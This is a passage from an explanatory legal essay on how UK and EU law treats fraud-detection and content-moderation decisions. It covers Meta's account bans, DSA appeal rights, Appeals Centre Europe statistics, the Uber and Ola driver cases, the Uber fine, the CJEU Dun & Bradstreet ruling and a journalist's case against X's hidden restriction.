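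Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace the commissioner's decision with its own. In February 2026 the tribunal found that Bunnings could reasonably believe it needed the system to deal with serious crime and protect its staff, so an exception to the consent rule applied. But it upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning. The danger to staff was a good reason not to ask each customer for permission, but it did not prevent the company from putting up a clear sign.

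### Rewriting the test by statute

British companies no longer have to strike a balance for some purposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added "recognised legitimate interests" to the UK's version of the GDPR, and the change took effect on 5 February 2026. The list covers:

- disclosure to a body that needs the data for a public task and has asked for it;
- national security, public security and defence;
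- emergencies;
- detecting, investigating or preventing crime, and catching or prosecuting offenders;
- safeguarding vulnerable people.

Fraud is a crime, so fraud prevention falls within the fourth item. Network security is not on the list and appears in the Act only as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest, which still requires the balancing test. Ministers can add purposes to the list by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval.

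A company that relies on the list of recognised interests must still show that the processing is necessary, and it cannot use a recognised interest for a solely automated decision. The UK now generally permits such decisions under the ordinary legitimate-interest ground if the company informs the person, lets them make their case and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data.

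| | EU legitimate interest | UK ordinary legitimate interest | UK recognised legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted aims | Any lawful interest | Any lawful interest | Those on the statutory list |
| Necessity test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balancing test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supports a solely automated decision | Only if contract, law or explicit consent also permits it | Yes, with safeguards | No |

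If the camera seller lived in Britain, the marketplace could therefore score her account for fraud without weighing her interests, but to have software alone close the account, it would have to rely on the ordinary ground, which requires weighing them.

The practical effect of the British rule depends on how strictly the regulator applies the necessity test. The Spanish hotel and Worldcoin both failed that test, so similar companies should still lose under the British rule. The lack of a balancing test matters more when a company has a minor aim and no less intrusive way to pursue it. Under its 2024 draft, the EDPB would have expected a company pursuing trivial fraud to lose, because the fraud did not justify the intrusion. The British clause covers any crime, however minor. It also recognises an interest in fighting crimes unrelated to a company's business, which the CJEU refused to recognise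 for Meta.

The EU's proposals are narrower. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, minimise the data and give people an unconditional right to object. The Commission also wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed.

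The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. They considered the AI clause unnecessary because companies could already use legitimate interest for AI in suitable cases. They also urged lawmakers to keep the principle that automated decisions are prohibited unless an exception applies.

The existing guidance supports their first point. McIntyre cites a December 2024 EDPB opinion that lists detecting fraudulent content and improving threat detection as possible legitimate interests in developing AI. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, apply the usual three conditions to companies that collect web pages for training. A new clause could still matter in practice, since a company could more easily argue from an article than from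 guidance that a court is free to ignore.

The member states have dropped the recasting of Article 22 but kept the looser version of its contract exception, which could help companies in disputes such as those over Uber's automated deactivations of drivers. The German journalist Rudl summed up the Council's October position on AI in a headline that translates as "More AI training, less data protection". These changes are not yet law.

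### The case for a broad ground

Defenders of a broad reading of legitimate interest would start with the people fraud harms, who also have interests and who stay exposed while a strict test delays a new fraud check. The GDPR also requires companies to secure the personal data they hold, so a regulator who makes security measures hard to justify may be undermining one part of the law to enforce another.

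Where a law specifically requires a check, a company can rely on a separate ground, legal obligation, and does not need to stretch legitimate interest. The argument for relying on legitimate interest is stronger for useful measures that no law prescribes in detail. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act protects platforms that voluntarily search for illegal content but does not require them to. When the EDPB (2026) consulted on how that law fits with the GDPR, respondents welcomed its view that legitimate interest may cover such searches.

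The European Banking Federation (EBF) told the EDPB that banks need personal data to train and test the AI systems that detect fraud and monitor transactions, and that without it nobody could guarantee the systems' accuracy. A poorly tested model also wrongly flags more innocent customers. These reasons justify using past transactions to build and test a model, but they do not settle how long a bank may keep the data or what else it may do with it.

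Assessing each use is a burden, especially for small companies. DIGITALEUROPE asked the EDPB not to require a full reassessment whenever a purpose evolves, and fraud systems change constantly. Companies could avoid much of this work if the assessment covered the purpose and the types of data. A marketplace could then adjust the weights in its fraud score every day, and would need a new assessment only when it added a new source of data or used the score for something else.

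A ride-hailing company in Estonia let drivers rate passengers to keep drivers safe, and at first claimed that its contract with passengers required this. Estonia's data protection authority, unusually, let the company switch its legal basis to legitimate interest afterwards, partly because its terms had already mentioned safety and security. In return, according to PPC Land, the company explained the ratings to passengers, let them challenge a rating, restricted which employees could see the scores and had a human review automated suspensions, while keeping the protection for drivers.

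## How do platforms ban accounts and hide posts without explaining why?

Unlike the Estonian company's passengers, many people who lose an account on a large social platform say they got neither an explanation nor a real chance to object. A security exception is sometimes the cause, but often the law requires an explanation and the platform sends a vague one, or an independent reviewer asks for the evidence and never receives it.

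### From a flag to a ban

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explained its procedure in unusual detail for the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and this June ruling was its first on a permanent ban.

Meta usually bans accounts for accumulating strikes. Software or another user flags a post, and if Meta finds a violation, it removes the post, tells the user which policy it broke and may record a strike. Meta normally gives no strike for posts more than 90 days old, and strikes expire after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning. Further strikes restrict the user's access to features such as livestreaming, and on Facebook they also lead to increasingly long suspensions. Meta disables an account that reaches a set number of strikes, with a separate limit for severe ones.

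Meta can also skip the strikes and disable an account after a single violation that it considers egregious. Examples include posting child sexual exploitation material, threatening to kill someone and certain activity involving high-risk drugs. The Board calls this the "one and done" approach. Reviewers decide case by case, weighing factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". Meta told the Board that this lets it be flexible and react quickly to dangerous accounts.

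The need for speed is a good reason to ban some users before hearing from them, since nobody should get ten warnings for death threats. But warnings also protect innocent people. Someone whom Meta wrongly penalises on the strike path hears about it several times before losing the account, while on the egregious path the first notice may be the ban itself. The need for speed ends once the account is closed, so it cannot justify withholding reasons afterwards.

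The Board's case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third insulted her sexually. She complained to people she knew at Meta, and the company removed the insult and recorded a strike. It identified the two threats only after she complained again, and then disabled the account, which was just short of the strike limit.

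The Oversight Board upheld the ban as necessary and proportionate but was less satisfied with Meta's system of penalties. Meta had restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the owner from livestreaming. Instagram has no temporary suspensions, so users can go straight from losing a feature that many of them never use to losing the account. Two of Meta's web pages also give different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, five strikes on one and ten on the other.

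The Board's main worry about the egregious path was that reviewers lack a clear framework. With criteria as open as "recent activity", two reviewers could look at the same account and reach opposite results. The Board accepted that some discretion is necessary, because rigid rules would miss unusual threats, but it wanted Meta to write and publish more detailed criteria. Publishing them would give offenders little help, since someone who posts a bullseye over a journalist's face already knows it is a threat.

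This was an easy case on the merits. Meta chose to refer it to the Board, the evidence was posts that anyone could look at, and the Board received no statement from the account holder. The case therefore shows that the egregious path can reach the right result, but not how often it fails to. The Board warned against treating the ruling as a general endorsement of Meta's approach to bans.

### What banned users complain about

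The Oversight Board invited public comments on the case and received more than 750 that met its terms. Most came from people describing the loss of their own accounts. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. Users complained that they never learned the reason, could not appeal, or had their appeals rejected within moments. Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support, and still got no meaningful help.

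The Board calls these complaints anecdotal, and they don't show how often the detector is wrong. People who have lost an account have a reason to write, and someone who did post such material has a reason to deny it. But such posts are rare among uploads, so even an accurate detector could flag many innocent users, as in fraud detection.

An accusation of child exploitation is also unusually hard to explain. A platform cannot send the image back to the user as evidence, and a detailed account of how the software found it might help a real offender avoid detection. The platform can still give the date of the post, the rule it allegedly broke and whether a person looked at it. If someone else had taken over the account, the date alone could help the user show that.

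Under the Board's principles for the industry, companies should tell users which rule they broke, whether a government asked for the ban and what part automation played. Users should still be able to see these reasons after losing the account, and to appeal in writing. The Board says an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process again. It wants companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially for one-and-done bans, where a single mistake means someone loses the whole account.

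Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these principles as guidance and made no formal recommendations to Meta. It also cannot help most of the people who wrote in, because its present charter does not let banned users appeal to it. It heard this case only because Meta asked it to.

### What European law requires

In the EU, much of what the Board recommends is already a legal duty. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text of the Council of the EU (2022), obliges every hosting service, from a small forum to Facebook, to send a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a user's post, stops payments, or suspends an account. The user must receive it no later than the date on which the restriction begins. It must cover:

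- the facts behind the decision, including whether someone reported the user;
- any use of automated tools to detect the content or decide the case;
- the law or contract term that the user allegedly broke, and why the content breaks it;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

Platforms must also give a statement of reasons for demotion, including hidden restrictions like Vinted's shadow blocking. An X user went to court in the Netherlands over a similar "shadow ban".

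Article 17 contains no general security exception. The closest equivalent is an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", for which platforms owe no statement of reasons. It is aimed at spam, since an explanation sent to a network of bots would reach only its operator. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of his commentary on the Act, stresses that the wording is narrow. The content must meet all three conditions, so war propaganda spread by bots would usually not qualify because it isn't commercial.

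The spam exception would not cover the camera seller with three lenses either, but the platform makes that judgment first, and if it wrongly classifies her as a spammer, she receives no notice to contest. In principle, she can still demand a review if she notices that her listings have vanished, because the right to complain in Article 20 has no such exception and the period for using it starts only when the platform informs the user.

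A platform also does not have to provide a statement of reasons if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if it acts on an official order under Article 9. Under such an order, it must pass on the authority's reasons, although Husovec notes that the order can delay or limit the explanation.

The Act treats the identity of people who report content more carefully. A platform must reveal it only where this is "strictly necessary". During the negotiations, some feared that anonymity would encourage malicious reports, while others feared that women who report harassment would face retaliation. Husovec explains that whether disclosure is necessary depends on what the accused user needs for a defence. A seller accused of infringing a trademark has to know who claims to own it. Someone accused of posting sexual images of children does not need to know who reported a picture to argue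 that it is not sexual.

### Where the duty runs out

Some restrictions fall outside Article 17. Internet access providers and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, do not have to give individual reasons or offer an appeal. Husovec writes that if a content delivery network scans its customers' material for child abuse images and closes an account, it must state its policy openly and apply it fairly, but it does not have to justify the particular decision.

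Changes to a recommendation system are harder to classify. He thinks each author should receive an explanation if a platform loads a blacklist of particular posts into its ranking software, but that a public description is enough if the platform trains the software to show less violence in general. The distinction is sensible, because a platform could hardly write to millions of people whenever it adjusts its ranking. But an author whose post has lost its audience cannot tell which of the two has happened.

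It is also unclear whether Article 17 covers bans that do not rest on a particular post. The article applies when the "information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, so a platform could argue that a suspicious pattern of logins is behaviour, not information, and falls outside the duty. Husovec reads the Act's definition of content moderation as covering users' behaviour as well as their posts, since lawmakers clearly meant to include both. On his reading, a marketplace that closes the camera seller's account because of her logins would owe her a statement of reasons.

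The Act leaves more room for secrecy in how much detail it requires, since a statement of reasons must be only "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A platform might argue that naming the signal behind a ban is not reasonably possible because fraudsters would exploit it. But the same paragraph of the Act also requires the statement to reasonably allow the user to appeal effectively. A notice that mentions only "suspicious activity" would be unlikely to meet this standard, even if the platform had a good reason to hide the exact signal.

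Platforms have also used security as a reason to make themselves hard to reach. Husovec reports that some providers used to limit their workload by capping the number of complaints about illegal content from one internet address or account, or by making complaining laborious. Article 16 now requires reporting systems to be easy to use, and he reads it as obliging providers to justify any security measure that makes reporting harder. The Act deals with abuse of these systems separately, in Article 23, which requires a platform to stop handling complaints from someone who often files manifestly unfounded ones, but only after a warning, for a limited time and after looking at the individual case.

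### Appeals inside and outside the platform

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt from this article unless their platform is very large, so a small forum must still explain a ban but does not have to run an appeals system.

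If Meta refuses appeals within moments, it is hard to see how qualified staff could have supervised those refusals. But the comments to the Oversight Board came from around the world, and a fast answer does not prove that no human was involved. The Commission has begun to examine platforms' appeal systems. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's preliminary findings, warns companies of fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

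Article 21 then lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The service costs them little or nothing, and a platform that loses must pay the body's fees. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. Users can also go to court at any time.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives figures for April 2025 to March 2026. When someone contests a suspension, the Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules and checks it against the platform's own policies. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision, which favours the user on procedural grounds without judging whether the ban was justified.

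The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. More than 5,000 of them were eligible by March 2026, but the Centre had received the relevant content and decided the case in fewer than 150. It overturned about 35% of those suspensions. Most of the remaining disputes involved Meta, which supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

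The Centre issued 7,378 default decisions across all types of dispute, 72% of its decisions. Roughly 1,200 concerned posts that platforms had removed and 1,100 concerned posts they had left up, so most of the remaining 5,000 or so must have concerned suspended accounts.

Appeals Centre Europe reports that platforms sometimes told it they could not locate the content, even though the user had supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were sufficient. In other cases they sent something else, such as the biography on the user's profile. Some argued that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeatedly sharing possibly harmful content, but the Centre disagrees.

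None of these is a security argument, and the gaming argument would be weak here anyway, because users know what they posted and showing a post to an independent body does not reveal how the platform found it. The argument might be stronger for bans based on a pattern of behaviour. Most of the suspended users in the eligible disputes had allegedly broken rules about accounts, and some of those bans may have had no decisive last post to send. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are discussing common standards, which could settle what a platform must supply in such cases. If the signals are sensitive, the platform could show them to the Centre alone, as in a closed review.

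Two cases against TikTok show how the Centre can review a ban when it has the material. A user in the Netherlands lost an account over content praising someone for throwing a brick into an apartment, and the Centre agreed that the content promoted violence. A user in Romania lost an account for alleged hate speech, but the Centre found that the content did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the Centre's recommendation to restore the content and remove the strike.

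A default decision rarely helps as much. The user doesn't learn what the platform thought they had done, and the platform can ignore the decision. The Centre still lacks consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions, and it hears every week from frustrated users who expected more. A platform that withholds the evidence may have to pay the fees, but it avoids scrutiny of the ban.

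A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline found that outside pressure sometimes worked better. More than 500 people told the BBC in 2025 that they had lost Facebook or Instagram accounts and could not appeal or reach anyone at Meta. The company repeatedly refused to comment on the general problem but frequently reversed bans when the BBC raised particular cases. The threatened journalist also needed contacts inside Meta to get help. TikTok told the BBC that it engaged with the Centre through meetings and emails, and YouTube said that it had agreed to share disputed content.

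The Centre also cannot help the people who complained most bitterly to the Oversight Board, because it does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. Someone whom Meta wrongly accuses of posting such material can complain to Meta, look for another certified body that covers the subject, or sue, but this very damaging accusation is among the hardest to have independently checked.

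### Why the success rates do not measure mistakes

The European Commission's figures are more encouraging. Its *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) adds that out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about major platforms and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they resolved. That total is far smaller than the number of decisions Appeals Centre Europe reports for itself, so the two counts must cover different things or different periods.

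The 30% and 35% figures describe different groups of cases, so together they do not show that platforms wrongly ban about one user in three.

| Figure | What it counts | How cases got in |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% of 165 million | Appeals to the platforms themselves, about both content and accounts | Users chose to appeal |
| About 35% of fewer than 150 | Suspensions that Appeals Centre Europe could examine | Users complained, and the platform then supplied the content |
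| 59% of nearly 3,000 | All disputes that the Centre could examine, including complaints about posts left online | The same |
| 72% of more than 10,200 | Default decisions | The platform did not supply the content |

The Commission's figure combines very different businesses. Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* compiles rates for individual services. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users appealed, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole gap between SHEIN and YouTube, because shops remove many product listings and, as Maynard suggests, restore them after a second look. A high rate can mean that a company makes many mistakes, corrects them willingly, or has users who appeal only when they have a strong case.

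The Centre's 35% has a different weakness. The platforms influenced which cases it could examine, so the figure is a poor guide to the rest. If the Centre received exactly 5,000 eligible disputes, examined 150 and overturned 52, the share of wrongful suspensions among the 5,000 could be anywhere from about 1%, if every suspension it could not examine was justified, to about 98%, if none was. For the same reason, the default decisions can't be counted as wrongful bans.

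These figures all leave out people who never appealed, perhaps because they did not know how or had given up. Only independent checks on a random sample of all bans could include them.

Article 15 of the Act requires all but small companies to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. But a low error rate across all content could hide a high rate for one serious accusation. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish the total number of accounts they disable and to report one-and-done bans separately. Those counts would at least show how many people lose an account without first receiving strikes.

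### What platforms may black out

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their services might spread illegal content, harm children or distort elections, and must pay for an independent audit. Article 42 requires them to publish the results within three months of receiving the audit report. These documents don't explain individual bans, but they could show whether a platform knows how often its systems make mistakes.

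Article 42(5) contains the security exception that Article 17 lacks. A platform may remove anything that could reveal confidential information, cause significant vulnerabilities for the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must send its reasons to the Commission and the national regulator.

The European Commission interprets this exception strictly in its guidance. Platforms may redact text only in exceptional cases and must justify each redaction. They must also mark the gaps, for instance with black bars, because readers can't tell that anything is missing from "silent redactions". A platform cannot declare a whole report confidential. To withhold information as confidential, it must show that few people know the information, that disclosure could cause serious harm, and that the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the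 public's interest in disclosure. Unjustified redactions may count as a breach of the Act.

The guidance sets out no similar test for what counts as a significant security vulnerability, so platforms that invoke security have more freedom to define the term. The public sees the redactions but not the reasons for them, which go only to regulators.

The first risk assessment reports appeared in late 2024. In *DSA risk assessment reports*, a guide for the DSA Observatory research project, Albert (2024) found blocks of blacked-out text in the reports from TikTok and X. Most other platforms seemed to have published theirs in full, or at least without marking any omissions. Albert could not tell whether the public versions matched those sent to regulators. If some platforms cut text without marking it, the reports with visible redactions would be more transparent than theirs.

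He also suggested that redactions were missing because many reports were too vague to contain anything worth hiding. The second round of reports supports this. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined what seven services had written about risks to elections and public debate. The reports listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures or measurable results, so outsiders could not check whether any of them worked. A company can keep its error rates hidden without a security exception if it never publishes them. The two organisations' scores depend on their own judgment, but anyone can check whether a report contains numbers.

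### Who checks the redactions

X sent its first report to the European Commission in September 2023. That same month, before X had published the report, a journalist requested it under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot force them to act, describes the case in its November 2025 *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*.

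In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into X, and in June 2024 it confirmed its refusal to release the report, now claiming a general presumption of non-disclosure. This would let it withhold the whole report without examining each part. EU courts have accepted such presumptions for merger and state-aid files, among others, and the Commission considered its DSA investigations similar. X published a redacted version in November 2024, on the last permitted day. The journalist objected that key parts were missing.

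The Ombudsman's staff inspected the complete report in a form of closed review, but they tested the Commission's refusal, not each of X's redactions. In her view, a document that the law requires a platform to publish cannot be entirely confidential. She called the blanket refusal maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the report individually, including the passages X had blacked out.

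In February 2026, the European Commission rejected the recommendation. It argued that releasing a report early would bypass the Act's timetable and could deprive the platform of its right to make redactions. It also said that if a platform did not respond when consulted, the Commission would have to decide which passages might endanger the security of the service, and the platform might then sue. The objection to early release has some force for the period before X published its report. The second argument is weaker, because the public needs a regulator to decide whether secrecy claims are justified.

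The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case in May and confirmed the finding of maladministration. The Ombudsman pointed out that if a possible lack of response were enough to justify refusing access, institutions could never release a document that someone else had written. She also rejected the Commission's claim that wanting to understand a platform's risks is a private interest, since those risks include identity theft and sexual violence.

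The case leaves X's redactions largely untested. The European Commission wrote that it had not contested the "confidential information" that X withheld, a phrase that suggests commercial secrecy more than security. It had earlier told the European Ombudsman that it generally assesses platforms' redactions and the reasons for them. But the Ombudsman noted that the Commission had not shared its assessment of X's report, so nobody outside could review it. The Commission tells platforms to justify each redaction individually, but the public cannot see whether it enforces this.

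The Commission has since added the presumption to its internal rules on access to documents, where it can cover any document that is part of a procedure under the Act. When the Ombudsman made her recommendation, challenges to those rules were pending before the EU's General Court, and she declined to assess the rules themselves until the court decided.

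## What did courts find when they tested the secrecy claims?

Unlike Appeals Centre Europe, which can only ask a platform for its evidence, a court can order a company to hand it over and penalize it for each day of delay. Judges in Amsterdam have done both to Uber and X, and in 2025 the CJEU explained how courts should handle claims that an explanation would reveal a secret. The companies lost most of these arguments, usually because they defended secrecy in general and could not say what harm disclosing a particular fact would do.

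### Did a person decide Uber's fraud bans?

Uber uses software that applies dozens of rules to detect fraud among its drivers. The company says two members of its risk team then examine each case, and its protocols require them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Four drivers lost their accounts under this system. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber sent each of them a message accusing them of fraud and calling its decision final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had allegedly done. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported the drivers' case in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

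In March 2021 the district court sided with Uber. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, another law firm's summary, shows how much the judges relied on the company's own description of its procedure. Uber told them that a specialised team investigated every fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, so in its view the bans were not solely automated decisions and Article 22 did not apply.

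The same court was stricter with Ola, a rival ride-hailing company whose computer system fined drivers for rides it classed as invalid. The court considered these fines serious enough to count as significant effects. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, it ordered Ola to tell drivers the "main assessment criteria and their role in the automated decision" so that they could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful.

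In a separate Uber case in April 2021, the court ruled without examining the evidence. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* describes Abdifatah Abdalla, a London driver whose account Uber closed after its app detected two sign-in attempts from different locations. Uber accused him of sharing the account. A month later London's transport authority revoked his private hire licence, so he could not drive for Uber's competitors either. The court ordered Uber to reinstate him and five other drivers. This was a default judgment, given because Uber did not contest the claim, so it does not settle whether the accusations were true. The case does show that a fraud flag on one platform can stop someone from working on others.

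The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reconsidered the four drivers' cases separately on 4 April 2023 and found that software alone had decided three of the bans. Uber had described its procedure but had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary in a database of labour rulings, the court had seen no examples or figures showing that the risk team in Kraków spoke to blocked drivers before deciding whether to make a block permanent. The reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of the judgment quoted by Fountain Court, a set of London barristers, one of whom had advised the drivers' lawyer.

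The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible, and its message had explained the accusation. Short accounts of the judgment sometimes miss that this driver's case ended differently. WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. That was the district court's view, and the appeal court upheld it for only one driver.

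Other companies are likely to have the same difficulty as Uber, because a company that says little about its reviews can hardly prove that they are real. For the driver who lost, the proof was a conversation with Uber. Uber could have talked with the other three drivers as well without revealing anything about its software.

### Why "it would help fraudsters" was not enough

The drivers' right to an explanation also depended on whether a person had decided the case. The appeal court read Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the right to information about the logic involved, as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in the commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). He notes that Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated, and that software often plays a crucial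 part in decisions that people formally make. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to explain why its software selected the case.

For the drivers who passed this test, the next dispute was about secrecy. Uber and Ola argued that information about their fraud detection was a trade secret and that drivers could use it to get round the systems. Uber added that competitors could take advantage of it too. The court did not need to separate the evasion argument from the commercial one, because both companies had refused to give any explanation at all.

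The court rejected the refusal on two grounds. First, the exception in Article 15(4) limits only a person's right to a copy of their data, and does not apply to information about automated decisions. Second, Dutch law lets a company refuse access to protect the rights of others, but only as far as this is necessary and proportionate. According to Metikoš, the court found that withholding everything was neither, because the companies could have given partial information and still protected their trade secrets well enough.

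The court therefore required partial disclosure. The companies had to name the factors in each decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. A driver might learn, for example, that cancelled rides counted for more than the place where he signed in, but the court did not require Uber to reveal thresholds such as how many cancellations trigger a ban. It ruled only that the risk of explaining fraud detection could not justify saying nothing.

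Two of the drivers, from Britain and Portugal, went back to the district court, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had supplied more details of its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but it had not explained the profiling, the factors or the logic behind the bans. It still argued that withholding this information protected its security and trade secrets, and it tried to reopen the question of whether the decisions had been automated. On 5 October 2023 the court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

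This account comes from the winning side, but it quotes the judge. She thought Uber might be withholding information to hide how it does business and makes money, though she did not say this was its real motive. A judge can hardly tell a security reason from a commercial one when the company reveals nothing.

### The €825 million fine

Drivers who sue can win an explanation for themselves, but a regulator can punish the practice as a whole. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, traces the fine to a complaint that the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

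According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings and deactivated accounts without human involvement. A suspicion of fraud led to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. In both cases the driver stopped earning through the platform. The €825 million fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

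Uber rejects the finding and is appealing, so a court may still overturn it. The company says it never automated permanent bans and closed 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If that is right, the regulator has misunderstood the most serious part of the case. The figure would still not include drivers whom the software temporarily locked out on suspicion of fraud. The need for speed can justify blocking an account first and reviewing it soon afterwards, but that justification weakens with each day the review is delayed.

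The argument that disclosure helps fraudsters game the system has almost no bearing on the ban on leaving decisions to software, because a company can have a competent employee check every fraud flag without telling a fraudster anything. Uber pleaded secrecy in the drivers' case to resist the duty to explain, but the fine concerns the ban.

At €4,000 a day, the penalties would take about 565 years to equal the fine.

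### Who weighs a trade secret?

The Amsterdam judges had rejected total secrecy, but they had not said how a court should handle a company that reveals some facts and withholds others. The CJEU addressed this on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to an Austrian woman, identified as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her financially unreliable. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to explain the logic of its assessment. Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* reports that the agency answered but withheld some information as a trade secret, relying on an Austrian provision that excluded access in such cases.

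The secrecy claim in CK's case was commercial, and nobody argued that CK would cheat on the next assessment. The judgment still matters for security cases because it sets out what a company must explain and who checks its reasons for withholding information.

Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that a person is entitled to all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company used her data automatically. According to Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš's (2025) expert opinion on the right of access, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, the company must therefore explain, in terms a layperson understands, how the system works and how it reached this particular result. A general description of the algorithm is not enough, but the law does not require the mathematical formula itself. The explanation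 must let people state their view and contest the decision.

The CJEU suggested explaining an automated decision by telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A marketplace could tell the camera seller that her account would have stayed open if she had not changed her bank details in the same week as her address. That would help her more than a page of model weights. It would also show a fraudster which change to avoid next time, so such explanations still carry the risk that companies invoke.

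The CJEU dealt with that risk by changing who assesses it. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret may have to give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests (Crowell, *Europe's highest court compels disclosure of automated decision making procedures and principles*, 2025). Because the result depends on the circumstances of each case, a national law cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved, as the Austrian provision did.

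### A hidden restriction on X

A dispute already under way in Amsterdam would put this kind of review into practice. On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch journalist writing a doctorate on automated decision-making, shared a news article on X about criticism of a European plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's scanner flagged his post because it contained the Dutch word for child pornography. For the next five days, his account and posts did not appear in searches.

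X did not tell him about the restriction. He found out when other users said they could not find him, and on 13 October he asked X for the data it held on the restriction and his account. Three days later X reviewed the post, found that the restriction was unjustified (a false positive) and lifted it, again without telling him what had happened.

On 14 November X replied by referring him to parts of its privacy policy. In an email that day, X said that its systems analyse posts that may be associated with child sexual exploitation and may restrict their reach, and that it had safeguards to avoid such restrictions on journalists and researchers. X did not identify the post that had set off the restriction until January 2024, after he had gone to court. Citing trade secrets, it refused to hand over the rest of what he wanted, including any blacklists he was on, the "reputation scores" X gave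 him and his record in Guano, an internal system that logs every action taken on an account.

The Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) ruled on 4 July in favour of Mekić, who had no lawyer. X had pointed out that he was a journalist who might want to write about its systems, but the judges saw no abuse of his rights, since people do not have to give a reason for requesting their own data. They accepted that the exception for the rights of others can protect a company's own trade secrets. But it did not excuse X's reply, which described only how the company might process data in general and left Mekić to work out what applied to him. The court said such information must be concrete and companies should avoid words like "may" and "possibly".

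A day later the Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) decided a small claim that Mekić had brought over the restriction itself. It held that the hidden restriction breached X's contract with him. It also held that X had violated Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which required a statement of reasons, and Article 12, which requires platforms to give users a point of contact. The court awarded the compensation he had asked for, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law for the Council of Europe.

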